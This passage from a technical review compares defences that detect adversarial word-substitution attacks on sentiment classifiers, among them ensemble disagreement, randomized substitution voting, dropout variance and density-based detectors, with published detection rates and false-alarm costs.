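which is twice the variance of the yes-or-no answers. In the seven studies where the students agreed most reliably, average disagreement among the models was 0.075 on texts that the students answered unanimously and 0.250 on texts that divided them. The higher figure is about what two dissenting models out of 13 would produce.

Clearer instructions can reduce this kind of disagreement. When Nakamura and colleagues added exact definitions and rules for mixed cases to one task, agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the students and most of the recent models also rose. Two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions, so an ensemble containing them might raise more false alarms.

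Financial sentences show a similar pattern. In *FinSentLLM* (2025), GPT-4o mini correctly labelled 95.2% of the Financial PhraseBank sentences on which all human annotators agreed, but only 82.9% when sentences with as little as 50% agreement were included.

Classifiers also struggle with sarcasm and mixed opinions. In *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, Shroff (2026) found that a RoBERTa classifier's average confidence was 0.741 on sarcastic tweets and 0.770 on others. The difference is real but too small to identify sarcasm reliably. The classifier's confidence was below 0.6 on 14% of Yelp reviews, and it got most of these wrong. Two language models' explanations for these reviews mention sarcasm, as well as criticism followed by a positive conclusion.

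These cases don't all produce the same kind of disagreement. A lukewarm review can split the votes while the variance stays low, but sarcasm can look much more like an attack. If a weak classifier confidently labels "Oh great, another Monday" positive and four stronger ones label it negative, the weak one will be the only one that is wrong, as the convolutional network was after PWWS. An operator can't tell from the probabilities alone whether the cause was an attack or sarcasm.

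*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared language models' scores for companies' earnings calls and found that much of the disagreement came from how particular models responded to particular texts. Hard-to-read wording wasn't the main reason the scores differed. An operator would therefore need to measure the normal disagreement for each combination of models and each kind of text before choosing a threshold.

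### Ensembles of large language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how well disagreement among large language models flags attacks on sentiment classifiers. The closest evidence concerns ordinary mistakes and attacks on other kinds of classifier.

The usual argument for voting assumes that models make mistakes independently. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula for the chance that a majority of k models is right, where k is odd and each is right with probability r:

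P = Σ C(k, i) rⁱ (1 − r)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, for i from (k + 1)/2 to k

Here C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i models from k. Five models that are each right 80% of the time would give a correct majority 94% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, the majority would be right only 80% of the time.

Real models' errors are partly correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Replacing weak classifiers with the best available models could therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder to detect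 by comparing answers. If the only labels are positive and negative, two classifiers that are both wrong always agree because there is only one wrong label.

Using models from many companies may add less variety than expected. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found little variety among models from 20 providers and suggests that their training data and methods have become similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often chose a wrong answer that many models shared.

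*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) compares language models without a vote, by measuring how improbable each token of one model's answer is under a second model. This could suit a chatbot that returns only the word "positive", and it is meant to catch confident errors. But Gorbett developed it for ordinary errors, and if an altered text misled both models, the second would also assign a high probability to the wrong answer.

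Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, tested an ensemble against attackers who knew its details. They combined BERT with four related classifiers to detect hate speech, rumours and extremist posts, and had a language model reword each post before classification. The table shows attack success rates on rumours; both cases include the rewording.

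| Attack | BERT alone | Five classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Misspellings (DeepWordBug) | 16.0% | 12.1% |
| Synonym swaps (the stricter version of TextFooler) | 16.4% | 15.2% |
| Rephrasing by a language model | 23.3% | 15.0% |
| Changes at several levels | 31.9% | 19.7% |

The extra classifiers helped least against synonym swaps, the kind of attack in SEPP's main experiment. All five came from the BERT family or were close to it, so a more varied ensemble might have done better. Chai and colleagues' full system also calculates the variance among the classifiers, but uses it to give less weight to versions of a post that the classifiers disagree about, not to flag adversarial text. The experiment therefore gives no true or false positive rate for disagreement.

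## Voting over altered copies of the same text

An operator with only one classifier can still look for disagreement by running it on several altered copies of the same text. This relies on attacks being easy to disrupt. A program such as TextFooler stops as soon as its replacement words move a text across the decision boundary, so further random changes will often restore the original label. Most ordinary texts should keep their label after the same changes.

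In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) used TextFooler to attack 1,000 news items that a convolutional network had sorted correctly by topic. They then hid 40% of the words at random in both the original and attacked versions. The network still labelled over 90% of the originals correctly, along with about half of the attacked versions. Replacing words with random synonyms worked better than hiding them, probably because the text kept more of its meaning.

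### Randomized Substitution and Vote

Their method, RS&V, collects synonyms for each word from WordNet and a word embedding. It makes 25 copies of the text, leaves the most common words alone, and replaces 80% of the others in a film review (60% in shorter texts) with randomly chosen synonyms. It then adds up the classifier's raw scores for each label:

voted label = the label y with the largest Σᵢ f_y(xᵢ), for i from 1 to k

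Here k is the number of copies and f_y(xᵢ) is the score for label y on copy i. If the voted label differs from the classifier's label for the input text, RS&V flags the text and returns the voted label.

TextFooler changed a negative review to "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality." If the classifier scores this text 0.42 for negative and 0.58 for positive, it wrongly chooses positive. The table shows five possible copies, each with five changed words. The copies and scores are illustrative.

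| Copy | Negative score | Positive score |
|---|---|---|
| The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are wholly alienated from world | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| The roles, thrown in impossibly designed circumstances, are totally estranged from realism | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| The persons, cast in incredibly engineered conditions, are fully separated from truth | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| The characters, put in hopelessly planned situations, are completely estranged from reality | 0.9 | −0.6 |
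| The figures, shot in impossibly engineered conditions, are entirely estranged from actuality | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 3.3 | −1.2 |

The vote is negative, so RS&V flags the review and corrects its label. The classifier still labels two of the copies positive, but only by small margins.

An attack is unlikely to survive intact when so many words are replaced. If it depends on three words and each has an 80% chance of being replaced, all three remain in fewer than 1% of copies. Some replacements make no sense. In one of Wang and colleagues' news examples, "puts users at risk" became "blue users at risk", but voting still gave the right topic. In their news tests, accuracy levelled off at about ten copies.

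On IMDB, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 91.9% to 9.5%, and RS&V raised it to 89.1%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 92.1% with RS&V, slightly higher than without it.

Wang and colleagues don't report a false positive rate, and accuracy on unaltered reviews can barely change even when there are many false alarms. With two labels, every false alarm reverses the label, which spoils a correct label or fixes a wrong one, and these effects can cancel out. The rise in accuracy from 91.9% to 92.1% is consistent with any false positive rate from 0.2% to 16%. The F1 score of 97.2%, which here combines precision with the true positive rate, lowers the upper limit to 6% if the test had equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary reviews.

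### Methods that need one extra run or a thousand

Frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS) makes a single altered copy of the text and uses no randomness. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) found that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. When PWWS attacked RoBERTa on IMDB, the words it removed typically appeared about 1,000 times in the training reviews, and their replacements about 80 times.

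FGWS therefore replaces each rare word with its most common synonym and runs the classifier again. It flags the text if

P(original label | text) − P(original label | copy) > γ

where γ is a threshold chosen by the operator. In one example, PWWS changed "smart" and "sweet" in a favourable review to "impertinent" and "odoriferous", and RoBERTa labelled it negative with a probability of 0.563. FGWS restored both words, and the negative probability fell to 0.001. The difference of 0.562 is a strong warning.

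VoteTRANS, by some of the researchers who developed SEPP, tests one word at a time. It replaces the word with each of its synonyms in turn and takes a majority vote on the resulting labels. If the vote for any word ties or goes against the original label, VoteTRANS flags the text and stops. It needs only labels, so it could work with a chatbot that returns a single word.

In most of its tests, *VoteTRANS* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2023) also gave RoBERTa a vote on every copy. If RoBERTa consistently disagrees with the victim, the vote ties and VoteTRANS flags the text. The method then partly repeats SEPP's comparison between classifiers. But it doesn't depend entirely on RoBERTa, since on news items it caught 94.8% of attacks without RoBERTa and 99.2% with it.

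The table compares the three methods on IMDB reviews that PWWS had altered to fool a convolutional network. The false positive rates are calculated from the published F1 scores, assuming equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary reviews. RS&V's results come from a separate experiment, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Extra model runs per review | True positive rate | False positive rate |
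|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 1 | 79.6% | 5% |
| RS&V | 25 | 90% or more | 11% or less |
| VoteTRANS, most important 5% of words | About 60 | 92.4% | 3% |
| VoteTRANS, all words | About 1,150 | 98.8% | 8% |

Checking every word catches more attacks but causes more false positives, because each extra word is another chance for a wrong vote. VoteTRANS's false positive rate may be higher than the table shows, because its test, like SEPP's, left out ordinary reviews that the network misclassified.

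VoteTRANS is slowest on unaltered text, because it stops early only when it detects something suspicious. With RoBERTa, it took 17.5 seconds on an unaltered IMDB review and 0.4 seconds on an altered one. An unaltered review of about 20 words took 1.1 seconds, so checking eight million posts of that length on one machine would take about 100 days. RS&V would need 200 million extra model runs for the same posts.

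### Random words instead of synonyms

El Lel and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether the replacement words need to be synonyms. Their first method, LRSM, makes nine copies of a text, replaces about a third of the content words in each with random words from the training data, and averages the classifier's predictions. An unrelated word removes an attacker's word as well as a synonym does, and a long review usually has many other clues to its sentiment. Choosing which words to replace uniformly at random worked better than concentrating on the most important ones.

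Their second method, WVVM, passes the answers from LRSM, RS&V and FGWS to a small classifier that learns to combine them. They tested both methods on IMDB and Yelp with 4,000 adversarial examples generated by PWWS, TextFooler and BAE against an LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT. Restored accuracy is the share of adversarial examples that receive the right label after the defence.

| Method | Average restored accuracy | Approximate false positive rate |
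|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 70.32% | 20% |
| RS&V | 75.66% | 21% |
| LRSM | 83.7% | 18% |
| WVVM, best version | 93.17% | 23% |

The false positive rates, again calculated from F1 scores, are too high for most uses. WVVM catches many more attacks than LRSM but also raises more false alarms. It was trained on the same three attacks used in the test, so it might do worse against an unfamiliar one.

RS&V did much worse in El Lel and colleagues' tests than in Wang and colleagues' tests. El Lel and colleagues added Yelp reviews and the BAE attack and chose their own settings for RS&V, which may explain part of the gap.

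LRSM sometimes corrected mistakes that had nothing to do with an attack. On IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler, it raised the LSTM's accuracy to 86%, compared with 83.4% on unaltered reviews. If the aim is to find attacks, such a correction counts as a false alarm.

### Varying both the copies and the models

The system that Chai and colleagues published in December 2025 combines rewritten copies with several classifiers. A Llama language model writes N new versions of a post, and M classifiers each give a probability for the original and every new version. The simplest form averages all M × (N + 1) probabilities.

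For a single classifier, Chai and colleagues prove that

P(correct label) ≥ 1 − σ² / ((N + 1) δ²)

where σ² is the variance of the classifier's probability across versions, and δ is the distance between its average probability and the decision threshold. If σ is 0.3 and δ is 0.2, the chance of a correct label is at least 62.5% with five new versions and 87.5% with 17.

The proof treats the classifier's errors on different versions as independent, which is optimistic when one language model writes them all from the same post. If the probabilities had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average would never fall below half the variance of a single probability, however many versions the operator added. The proof also assumes that the classifier is right on average across the new versions. If a phrase that every version keeps causes the classifier to make errors, adding more versions won't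 help.

In tests on posts containing rumours, most of the protection came from the copies. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against BERT.

| Attack | Original post only | With new versions |
|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 56.9% | 16.0% |
| Synonym swaps | 58.3% | 16.4% |
| Rephrasing by a language model | 43.6% | 23.3% |

Adding the other four classifiers lowered these rates further, mainly for rephrased posts. A rephrased post may mislead BERT through its overall wording rather than through a few words, and a different classifier may not make the same mistake.

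The full system gives less weight to versions on which the classifiers disagree, and to classifiers whose answers vary between versions. Removing these variance-based starting weights lowered accuracy under known attacks only from 85.6% to 84.8%. Chai and colleagues also tried detecting adversarial posts instead of correcting their labels, but found this less effective.

Much of this should carry over to sentiment, since rewording a post should preserve an opinion just as it should preserve a rumour. The rumour posts averaged about 21 words, so they are closer in length to tweets than IMDB reviews are. But a language model may rewrite a sarcastic "great, another share sale" as sincere praise, or soften an angry complaint until a classifier labels it neutral. Before relying on the vote, an operator would need to check how often rewording changes the sentiment of ordinary posts.

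### Short posts, missing synonyms and misspellings

These methods work less well on short texts. Mozes and colleagues tested FGWS on RoBERTa with a threshold meant to allow false alarms on about 10% of ordinary texts. It caught 76.4% of PWWS attacks on IMDB but only 65.6% on the much shorter SST-2 sentences, where it also raised slightly more false alarms. With stricter thresholds, at false alarm rates of 1% to 5%, it caught between 31.7% and 67.2% of attacks on SST-2, depending on the attack and the threshold.

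VoteTRANS did worse on short texts, mainly because of false alarms. With DistilBERT as the victim model, it caught 98.4% of PWWS attacks on IMDB and 88.0% on Rotten Tomatoes sentences, but its false positive rate rose from about 5% to 22%. Nguyen-Son and colleagues suggest that people recheck suspicious short texts, which are often visibly unnatural. This would mean rechecking more than a fifth of unaltered short texts.

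Wang and colleagues didn't test RS&V on short sentiment texts. Their shortest collection, questions sorted by topic, averaged 32 words.

Poor synonyms cause errors in both directions. In an ordinary film review, FGWS changed "Tony Hawk", the skateboarder, to "Kevin pitch". This and other changes flipped the label from negative to positive. In another review, it changed "wholeheartedly recommend" to "disagree recommend". FGWS can also miss an attack that uses a fairly common word. When GeneticAttack changed "the same old killings" to "the same ancient killings", FGWS didn't replace "ancient", and the label stayed wrong.

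Investors' slang would probably cause similar trouble. "I bought puts" means that the writer is betting on a fall in price, and replacing "puts" with the synonym "places" makes the sentence meaningless. A vote can outweigh a few bad copies, but not if every synonym for the most important word is wrong. LRSM doesn't need synonyms, though in a five-word post it might replace the only word that expresses an opinion.

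A misspelled word may have no synonyms, or the wrong ones. "Herat", one of DeepWordBug's misspellings of "heart", is also a city in Afghanistan, so its neighbours in a word embedding are probably other Afghan cities. RS&V can still change the words around it, but this may not help if the misspelling alone flips the label.

VoteTRANS can make its altered copies by misspelling words instead of swapping synonyms. When it used the same kinds of misspelling as the attack designed by Pruthi and colleagues, it caught 98.4% of the adversarial IMDB reviews aimed at a convolutional network. But its F1 score of 82.0% implies a false positive rate of about 42%, probably because adding a typo to an ordinary review often changes the network's label. Correcting the spelling first, or having a language model reword the text, looks more practical.

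### An attacker who knows of the vote

In the tests of RS&V described so far, the attacker fooled the classifier without knowing about the detector. Wang and colleagues also attacked the classifier and detector together, so an altered text had to get past both. They used a convolutional network that sorts news by topic, not sentiment. The table shows its accuracy, which was 91.3% on unaltered news with either defence. HLA is an attack that needs only labels.

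| Defence and attacker | GeneticAttack | PWWS | PSO | TextFooler | HLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS, attacker unaware | 76.2% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| FGWS, attacker aware | 48.3% | 45.4% | 42.7% | 50.7% | 50.9% |
| RS&V, attacker unaware | 84.1% | 85.1% | 86.8% | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| RS&V, attacker aware | 83.3% | 81.4% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 89.4% |

FGWS fails because its rule is fixed and an attacker can easily avoid it by choosing common replacement words. RS&V loses almost no accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that its randomness disrupts the attacker's search, since the same text gets slightly different scores each time.

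This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the attack programs were not designed for a classifier whose output varies between queries. A more determined attacker could query each candidate several times and average the scores, or look for replacements whose synonyms also push the classifier towards the wrong label. RS&V's results are fairly stable with ten or more copies, so averaging might not take many extra queries.

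Nguyen-Son and colleagues ran a similar test on VoteTRANS with PWWS. On IMDB, the attack fooled an unprotected convolutional network every time, but got past both the network and VoteTRANS only 4.3% of the time. Here too, they added a condition to an existing attack rather than designing one to beat the vote.

An attacker could also use text that still fools the classifier after a few words are replaced. If a web page hides "losses and layoffs" in a headline, most synonyms for those words are just as negative, so the altered copies will get the same wrong label. The attacker could also use the stronger version of TextFooler, which leaves the classifier confident in the wrong label, so random changes are less likely to reverse it. On news items that the classifier mislabeled with at least 90% confidence, VoteTRANS's F1 score was only 79.2%.

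## Dropout variance and confidently wrong predictions

An operator can slightly alter the classifier, rather than the text, and see whether its answer changes. Dropout does this without training a second model, by switching off random parts of the network. Yin and colleagues used it in ADDMU, a 2022 detector for BERT and RoBERTa, then the standard text classifiers. Their tests matter more than the detector, which is now mainly of historical interest. The tests showed that several detectors caught adversarial texts mostly because the classifier had low confidence in its predictions on them, and an attacker can easily raise that confidence.

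### One classifier as an ensemble

Developers normally use dropout only during training. At each step they switch off a random share of the network's internal values, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. In normal use every value stays on, and the same text always gets the same probabilities. If an operator leaves dropout on, each run uses a slightly different network, and several runs form an ensemble without the need to train more than one model.

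For BERT, Yin and colleagues switched off 20% of the values and ran the classifier ten times. They measured model uncertainty as the variance defined earlier, calculated across these runs instead of across separate classifiers.

Suppose five runs give one review positive probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.94, and give another 0.99, 0.99, 0.60, 0.98 and 0.94. The averages are 0.96 and 0.90, so both reviews look clearly positive. But the variances are 0.0002 and 0.023, so only the second would look suspicious.

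The dropout runs share training data, a tokeniser and weights, so they differ less than separately trained classifiers and will probably make many of the same mistakes.

ADDMU adds a second score, data uncertainty, which is closely related to voting over altered copies. It makes 100 copies of the text, hides between 10% and 40% of the words in each, and runs the classifier with dropout off:

DU(x) = (1/N) Σₖ (1 − p_y(xₖ))

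N is the number of copies, and p_y(xₖ) is the probability of label y for copy k, where y is the label of the full text. If that probability averages 0.7 across the copies, the score is 0.3.

The two scores have different scales, so ADDMU converts each into the share of ordinary training texts that score at least as high. Suppose 5% of ordinary texts have a model uncertainty as high as this one's, and 20% have a data uncertainty as high. Fisher's method, an old way of combining statistical tests, gives

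X = −2 (ln 0.05 + ln 0.20) = 9.2

If the two scores were independent, only 5.6% of ordinary texts would reach 9.2. They aren't independent, since an ambiguous sentence can raise both. This does little harm because Yin and colleagues set the threshold by the share of ordinary texts it flags, so only the ranking of the texts matters.

For BERT, ADDMU also averages the model uncertainty over ten copies of the text with some words hidden, so the full procedure appears to need about 200 model runs per text. ADDMU is described as unsupervised, but settings such as the dropout rate were chosen by testing them on 100 attacked texts from each dataset.

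### Attacks that stop too early

TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so the wrong label often has a probability only slightly above one half. The classifier is usually more confident on ordinary texts. A detector can therefore score well by flagging low confidence, even if it would miss the same kind of tampering in a text that the classifier labels confidently.

Yin and colleagues found that RDE, then the leading detector, mostly caught adversarial texts whose two most likely labels had similar probabilities and mostly missed the others. RDE comes from *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* by Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022).

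For a harder test, Yin and colleagues used the stronger version of TextFooler, which continues until the classifier is confident in the wrong label, and changed other attacks in the same way. They call the resulting texts far-boundary examples. For reviews and news, they required 90% confidence, which gave the adversarial texts about the same average confidence as ordinary ones. In one example, a football fan writes that the Steelers "still rock with six rings". Changing "rock" to "trembles" gives the wrong label a probability of 57%, and also changing "still" to "again" raises it to 95%.

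Making the model more confident in its wrong predictions took little extra effort. On SST-2, ordinary TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 4.5% with 95 queries per sentence, while the far-boundary version reduced it to 6.5% with 108. Across three attacks, people's average rating of how well the meaning was preserved fell only from 3.96 to 3.90 out of 5.

The table shows the share of TextFooler's SST-2 sentences that each detector caught, with a false positive rate of 10%.

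| Detector | Ordinary attack | Far-boundary attack |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 64.0% | 31.2% |
| RDE | 62.9% | 31.9% |
| FGWS (replacing rare words) | 62.9% | 61.8% |
| Improbable wording, according to GPT-2 | 31.2% | 41.9% |
| ADDMU | 67.1% | 62.0% |

ADDMU runs the classifier about 200 times. Compared with checking the classifier's confidence once, it gains only three percentage points on ordinary attacks but catches twice as many far-boundary attacks. FGWS does almost as well with one extra run, although an attacker who knows about it can easily avoid it.

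RDE, one of the older detectors, became much weaker on far-boundary texts but still beat random guessing. It caught 31.9% of the attacks, with an F1 score of 45.0% and an AUC of 81.5%. A detector that flagged 10% of texts at random would catch 10% of the attacks and have an F1 score of 17%. Yin and colleagues are too harsh when they describe the older detectors as worse than random guessing on these texts, because they compare the detectors' F1 scores with 50%.

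### Variance on its own

ADDMU's main results don't show how much dropout contributes, because they also include the score from hidden words, but the appendix gives results for model uncertainty alone. Each cell below shows the detection rate for ordinary attacks, then for far-boundary ones, again on SST-2 with a 10% false positive rate.

| Classifier and attack | Low confidence | Dropout variance | ADDMU |
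|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, TextFooler | 64.0% → 31.2% | 51.9% → 54.4% | 67.1% → 62.0% |
| BERT, BAE | 45.1% → 12.8% | 41.7% → 49.7% | 45.9% → 51.4% |
| BERT, TextBugger | 72.3% → 34.8% | 67.4% → 55.9% | 73.3% → 50.5% |
| RoBERTa, TextFooler | 71.0% → 55.3% | 78.0% → 55.9% | 78.4% → 54.6% |
| RoBERTa, TextBugger | 74.7% → 57.5% | 78.3% → 58.5% | 78.8% → 64.9% |

With BERT, variance caught fewer ordinary attacks than low confidence did, but many more far-boundary ones. The difference between variance and the full ADDMU is less certain, because there were only 295 far-boundary TextFooler sentences and the appendix lists ADDMU's rate on them as 59.4% instead of 62.0%.

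The BERT figures also don't isolate the effect of dropout, because Yin and colleagues averaged the variance over copies of each text with some words hidden. Some of the benefit may come from hiding the attacker's changes. Yin and colleagues skipped this step for RoBERTa, so those results are a cleaner test of dropout, and they are weaker. On far-boundary texts from TextFooler and TextBugger, variance caught almost exactly as many as low confidence did.

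Variance did better than low confidence on RoBERTa's other far-boundary texts. It caught 43.4% of those from BAE, while low confidence caught about 32%, a figure calculated from its F1 score. For misspellings, variance caught 64.1% and low confidence 40.6%, although the test probably included only 64 texts, judging by the percentages. Variance also had a higher AUC on the TextFooler texts (89.2% compared with 85.0%), so it ranked them better overall, even though the two methods performed equally at this threshold.

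One reason for the fall with RoBERTa may be that variance partly depends on confidence. With two labels, let d be the difference between their raw scores. For small changes in d,

variance of p ≈ [p(1 − p)]² × variance of d

At p = 0.5 the first factor is 0.0625, and at p = 0.95 it is about 0.0023, which is 28 times smaller. An attack that raises the classifier's confidence therefore lowers the variance, unless the raw scores become much less stable. Measuring the variance of the raw scores would avoid this effect and might work better on confident mistakes.

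The far-boundary attack is also not fully adaptive, because it raises confidence but isn't designed to make the dropout runs agree. An attacker who knew about ADDMU could keep searching until the variance was low too, and these results don't show how often that would work.

Users of commercial chatbots generally can't switch on dropout, but they can ask the same question several times. Shroff asked a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, for the sentiment of 300 tweets, ten times each, and measured the share of answers that differed from the most common one. That share predicted the model's mistakes with an AUC of only 64.6%. The figure is uncertain because the tweets had no sentiment labels, so Shroff used a majority vote of the model's answers as the reference. The tweets also weren't adversarial, so the experiment shows only that disagreement among repeated answers is a weak signal of ordinary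 errors.

### Missed texts that had changed their meaning

Some of ADDMU's apparent failures were texts that no longer expressed the original sentiment. Yin and colleagues asked three online workers to relabel each altered review as positive or negative, and compared the reviews that ADDMU had caught with those it had missed. The last column below estimates the detection rate for texts that kept their sentiment, based on their figures.

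| Reviews and attack | Caught by ADDMU | Sentiment changed, caught texts | Sentiment changed, missed texts | Estimated detection rate, sentiment unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 67.1% | 12.9% | 36.0% | 74% |
| SST-2, BAE | 45.9% | 13.6% | 59.7% | 65% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 78.7% | 21.1% | 41.1% | 83% |
| Yelp, BAE | 72.5% | 22.9% | 42.5% | 78% |

BAE changed "bright" to "bad" in a sentence that said most new movies have "a bright sheen". Both BERT and human readers then changed their labels from positive to negative. The altered sentence is an ordinary negative one, so there is no reason to expect the dropout runs to disagree about it. A detector that sees only the altered text can't distinguish it from a sentence originally written that way.

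ADDMU's reported rate of 45.9% for BAE on SST-2 therefore understates how well it detects real adversarial examples. Of every 1,000 BAE texts, it caught 459 and missed 541. About 397 of the caught texts and 218 of the missed texts had kept their sentiment, so the corrected rate is 397 out of 615 real adversarial examples, or 65%. This correction also reduces the gap in detection rate between BAE and TextFooler from 21 percentage points to about nine.

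About 39% of the BAE examples had changed sentiment. Yin and colleagues write that more than half had, but this is true only of the missed examples.

The corrections are approximate because some apparent changes may be the workers' own labelling errors. We can't correct the far-boundary rates in the same way because the workers relabelled only ordinary attacks.

### Detecting unusual texts by density

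Robust density estimation (RDE) needs only one run of the classifier. Just before BERT assigns a label, it represents the text as 768 numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. Training texts with the same label form a cloud of points, and RDE flags a text if its point lies outside the cloud for its predicted label.

If z is the text's point, μ the centre of the cloud and Σ a table describing its spread, the text's likelihood is proportional to

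exp[ −½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ]

The part after −½ is the squared distance from the centre, adjusted for the cloud's width in each direction. The same distance therefore increases this value more in a direction where ordinary texts barely vary than in one where they vary a lot.

The shape of a cloud of points is hard to estimate reliably in 768 dimensions, so Yoo and colleagues reduce the dimensions to 100 and ignore training texts that lie far from the rest. At a 10% false positive rate, these two steps raised detection of TextFooler attacks on SST-2 from 33.3% to 66.1%. On the longer IMDB reviews, RDE caught 96.6%.

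Yoo and colleagues had also tested confident mistakes, by making TextFooler continue its attack until BERT was 90% confident in the wrong label. RDE's AUC on IMDB fell only from 97.7% to 94.7%, but a small fall in AUC can accompany a large fall in detection rate. In Yin and colleagues' test on SST-2, RDE's AUC fell by five points while its detection rate at 10% false positives halved.

Yoo and colleagues partly repaired RDE by briefly retraining BERT on 80 adversarial texts from ordinary attacks, so that such texts would lie between the clouds. This raised the AUC to 95.6%. To imitate an attacker with full access, they then tried an attack that continued until BERT was completely misled. The resulting texts evaded RDE, but they had more grammatical errors and strayed further from the original meaning.

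RDE's results also vary between studies and classifiers. On Yelp, Yoo and colleagues report that it caught 97.9% of TextFooler's attacks on BERT, but Yin and colleagues report 72.0% at the same false positive rate. The reason for the difference is unclear. In Yin and colleagues' tests on an LSTM classifier, RDE's F1 score was 15.6%, about the same as random flagging, while ADDMU's was 93.7%.

### Do newer detectors face confident mistakes?

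Several newer detectors hide or replace suspicious words and check how the classifier reacts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, hide each word in turn and have RoBERTa suggest three replacements. Their detector, MLMD, runs the victim on every rebuilt text and calculates

S = (number of rebuilt texts whose label changes) / (3 × number of words)

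Ordinary texts usually score close to zero. Scoring a 20-word sentence takes 60 runs of the victim model, or 18 with a faster version that checks only the 30% of words with the largest gradients.

Against TextFooler's attacks on BERT, MLMD correctly classified 87.4% of SST-2 texts as adversarial or ordinary, compared with 76.9% for FGWS. Its F1 score of 87.9% implies that it caught about 92% of the attacks and flagged about 17% of ordinary texts. These figures aren't directly comparable with ADDMU's, because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score instead of fixing the false positive rate.

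Zhang and colleagues explain that TextFooler is relatively easy to detect because its texts stay close to the decision boundary, but they don't report a test on texts far from it. MLMD could be vulnerable to such texts because it replaces only one word at a time. Suppose an attacker makes three harmful swaps, and any two are enough to keep the wrong label. Undoing one swap then never restores the right label, and S could be zero. They argue that adaptive attacks would be difficult because a text has to be normal according to RoBERTa to escape detection, but they don't test any.

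Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use ELECTRA, a language model whose training included spotting words that another model had replaced. RTD-Guard hides the five tokens that ELECTRA finds most suspicious, runs the victim again and calculates

score = (P(original label | text) − P(original label | text with hidden tokens))²

By default, the detector flags a text if the score is above 0.09, meaning the probability changed by more than 0.3. At a false positive rate of 10%, it caught 98.5% of TextFooler's attacks on IMDB and 99.1% on Yelp. It processed 2,444 news items in 35 seconds, so eight million texts of that length would take about 32 hours on the same computer, far less than VoteTRANS would need.

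Zhu and colleagues assume that attacks often push a text only just past the decision boundary, and their main tests use Yoo and colleagues' collection of ordinary attacks. But RTD-Guard may detect far-boundary texts better than MLMD does, because it hides five tokens at once. It also looks for odd wording, and the two wording-based methods in Yin and colleagues' tests, FGWS and GPT-2, performed well. Short texts may be harder for RTD-Guard, because five tokens are roughly a quarter of a typical SST-2 sentence and could include the only word that expresses an opinion. The main tests cover only longer texts.

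UAPAD, a 2023 detector that Rusert (2025) describes in *RedHerring Attack*, also relies on adversarial texts being closer to the decision boundary than ordinary ones. VoteTRANS is a partial exception, since its developers tested news items that the classifier confidently got wrong. Yin and colleagues' 2022 experiments remain the most direct evidence for sentiment.

### One hundred attacks among 100,000 texts

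False alarms greatly outnumber correct ones when attacks are rare. The table shows by how much for each detector, assuming an operator checks 100,000 texts, 100 of which are adversarial. *The Best Defense is Attack* (2023) reports a false positive rate of about 2% for its system, *RAPID*, in which the detector is trained together with the classifier. The *RAPID* row assumes that it catches every attack.

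| Detector and test | Attacks flagged | Ordinary texts flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADDMU, SST-2, ordinary attack | 67 | 9,990 | 0.7% |
| ADDMU, SST-2, far-boundary attack | 62 | 9,990 | 0.6% |
| MLMD, SST-2 | About 92 | About 17,000 | 0.5% |
| RTD-Guard, IMDB | About 98 | 9,990 | 1.0% |
| RAPID, if it caught everything | 100 | About 2,000 | 4.8% |

Lowering the false positive rate greatly increases the share of correct alarms, which barely changes when the detector catches more attacks. ADDMU would have to flag only about one ordinary text in 1,500 for half of its alarms to be correct at the same detection rate. Its published results don't show how many attacks it would catch at such a strict threshold.

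Yoo and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect. On IMDB, RDE caught 98.8% of attacks from a strict version of TextFooler, and its F1 score was 95.0% with equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary reviews. With about nine ordinary reviews for each adversarial one, the detection rate stayed the same but the F1 score fell to 73.7%.

Checking the alarms by hand would be expensive. When Yin and colleagues relabelled reviews, three workers judged each one, taking about ten seconds and earning five cents per judgment. At those rates, checking ADDMU's 10,057 alarms would take 84 hours of work and cost about $1,500, or $22 for each attack found. Attackers could raise the cost by deliberately triggering false alarms on texts that the classifier labels correctly, which Rusert shows people can do.

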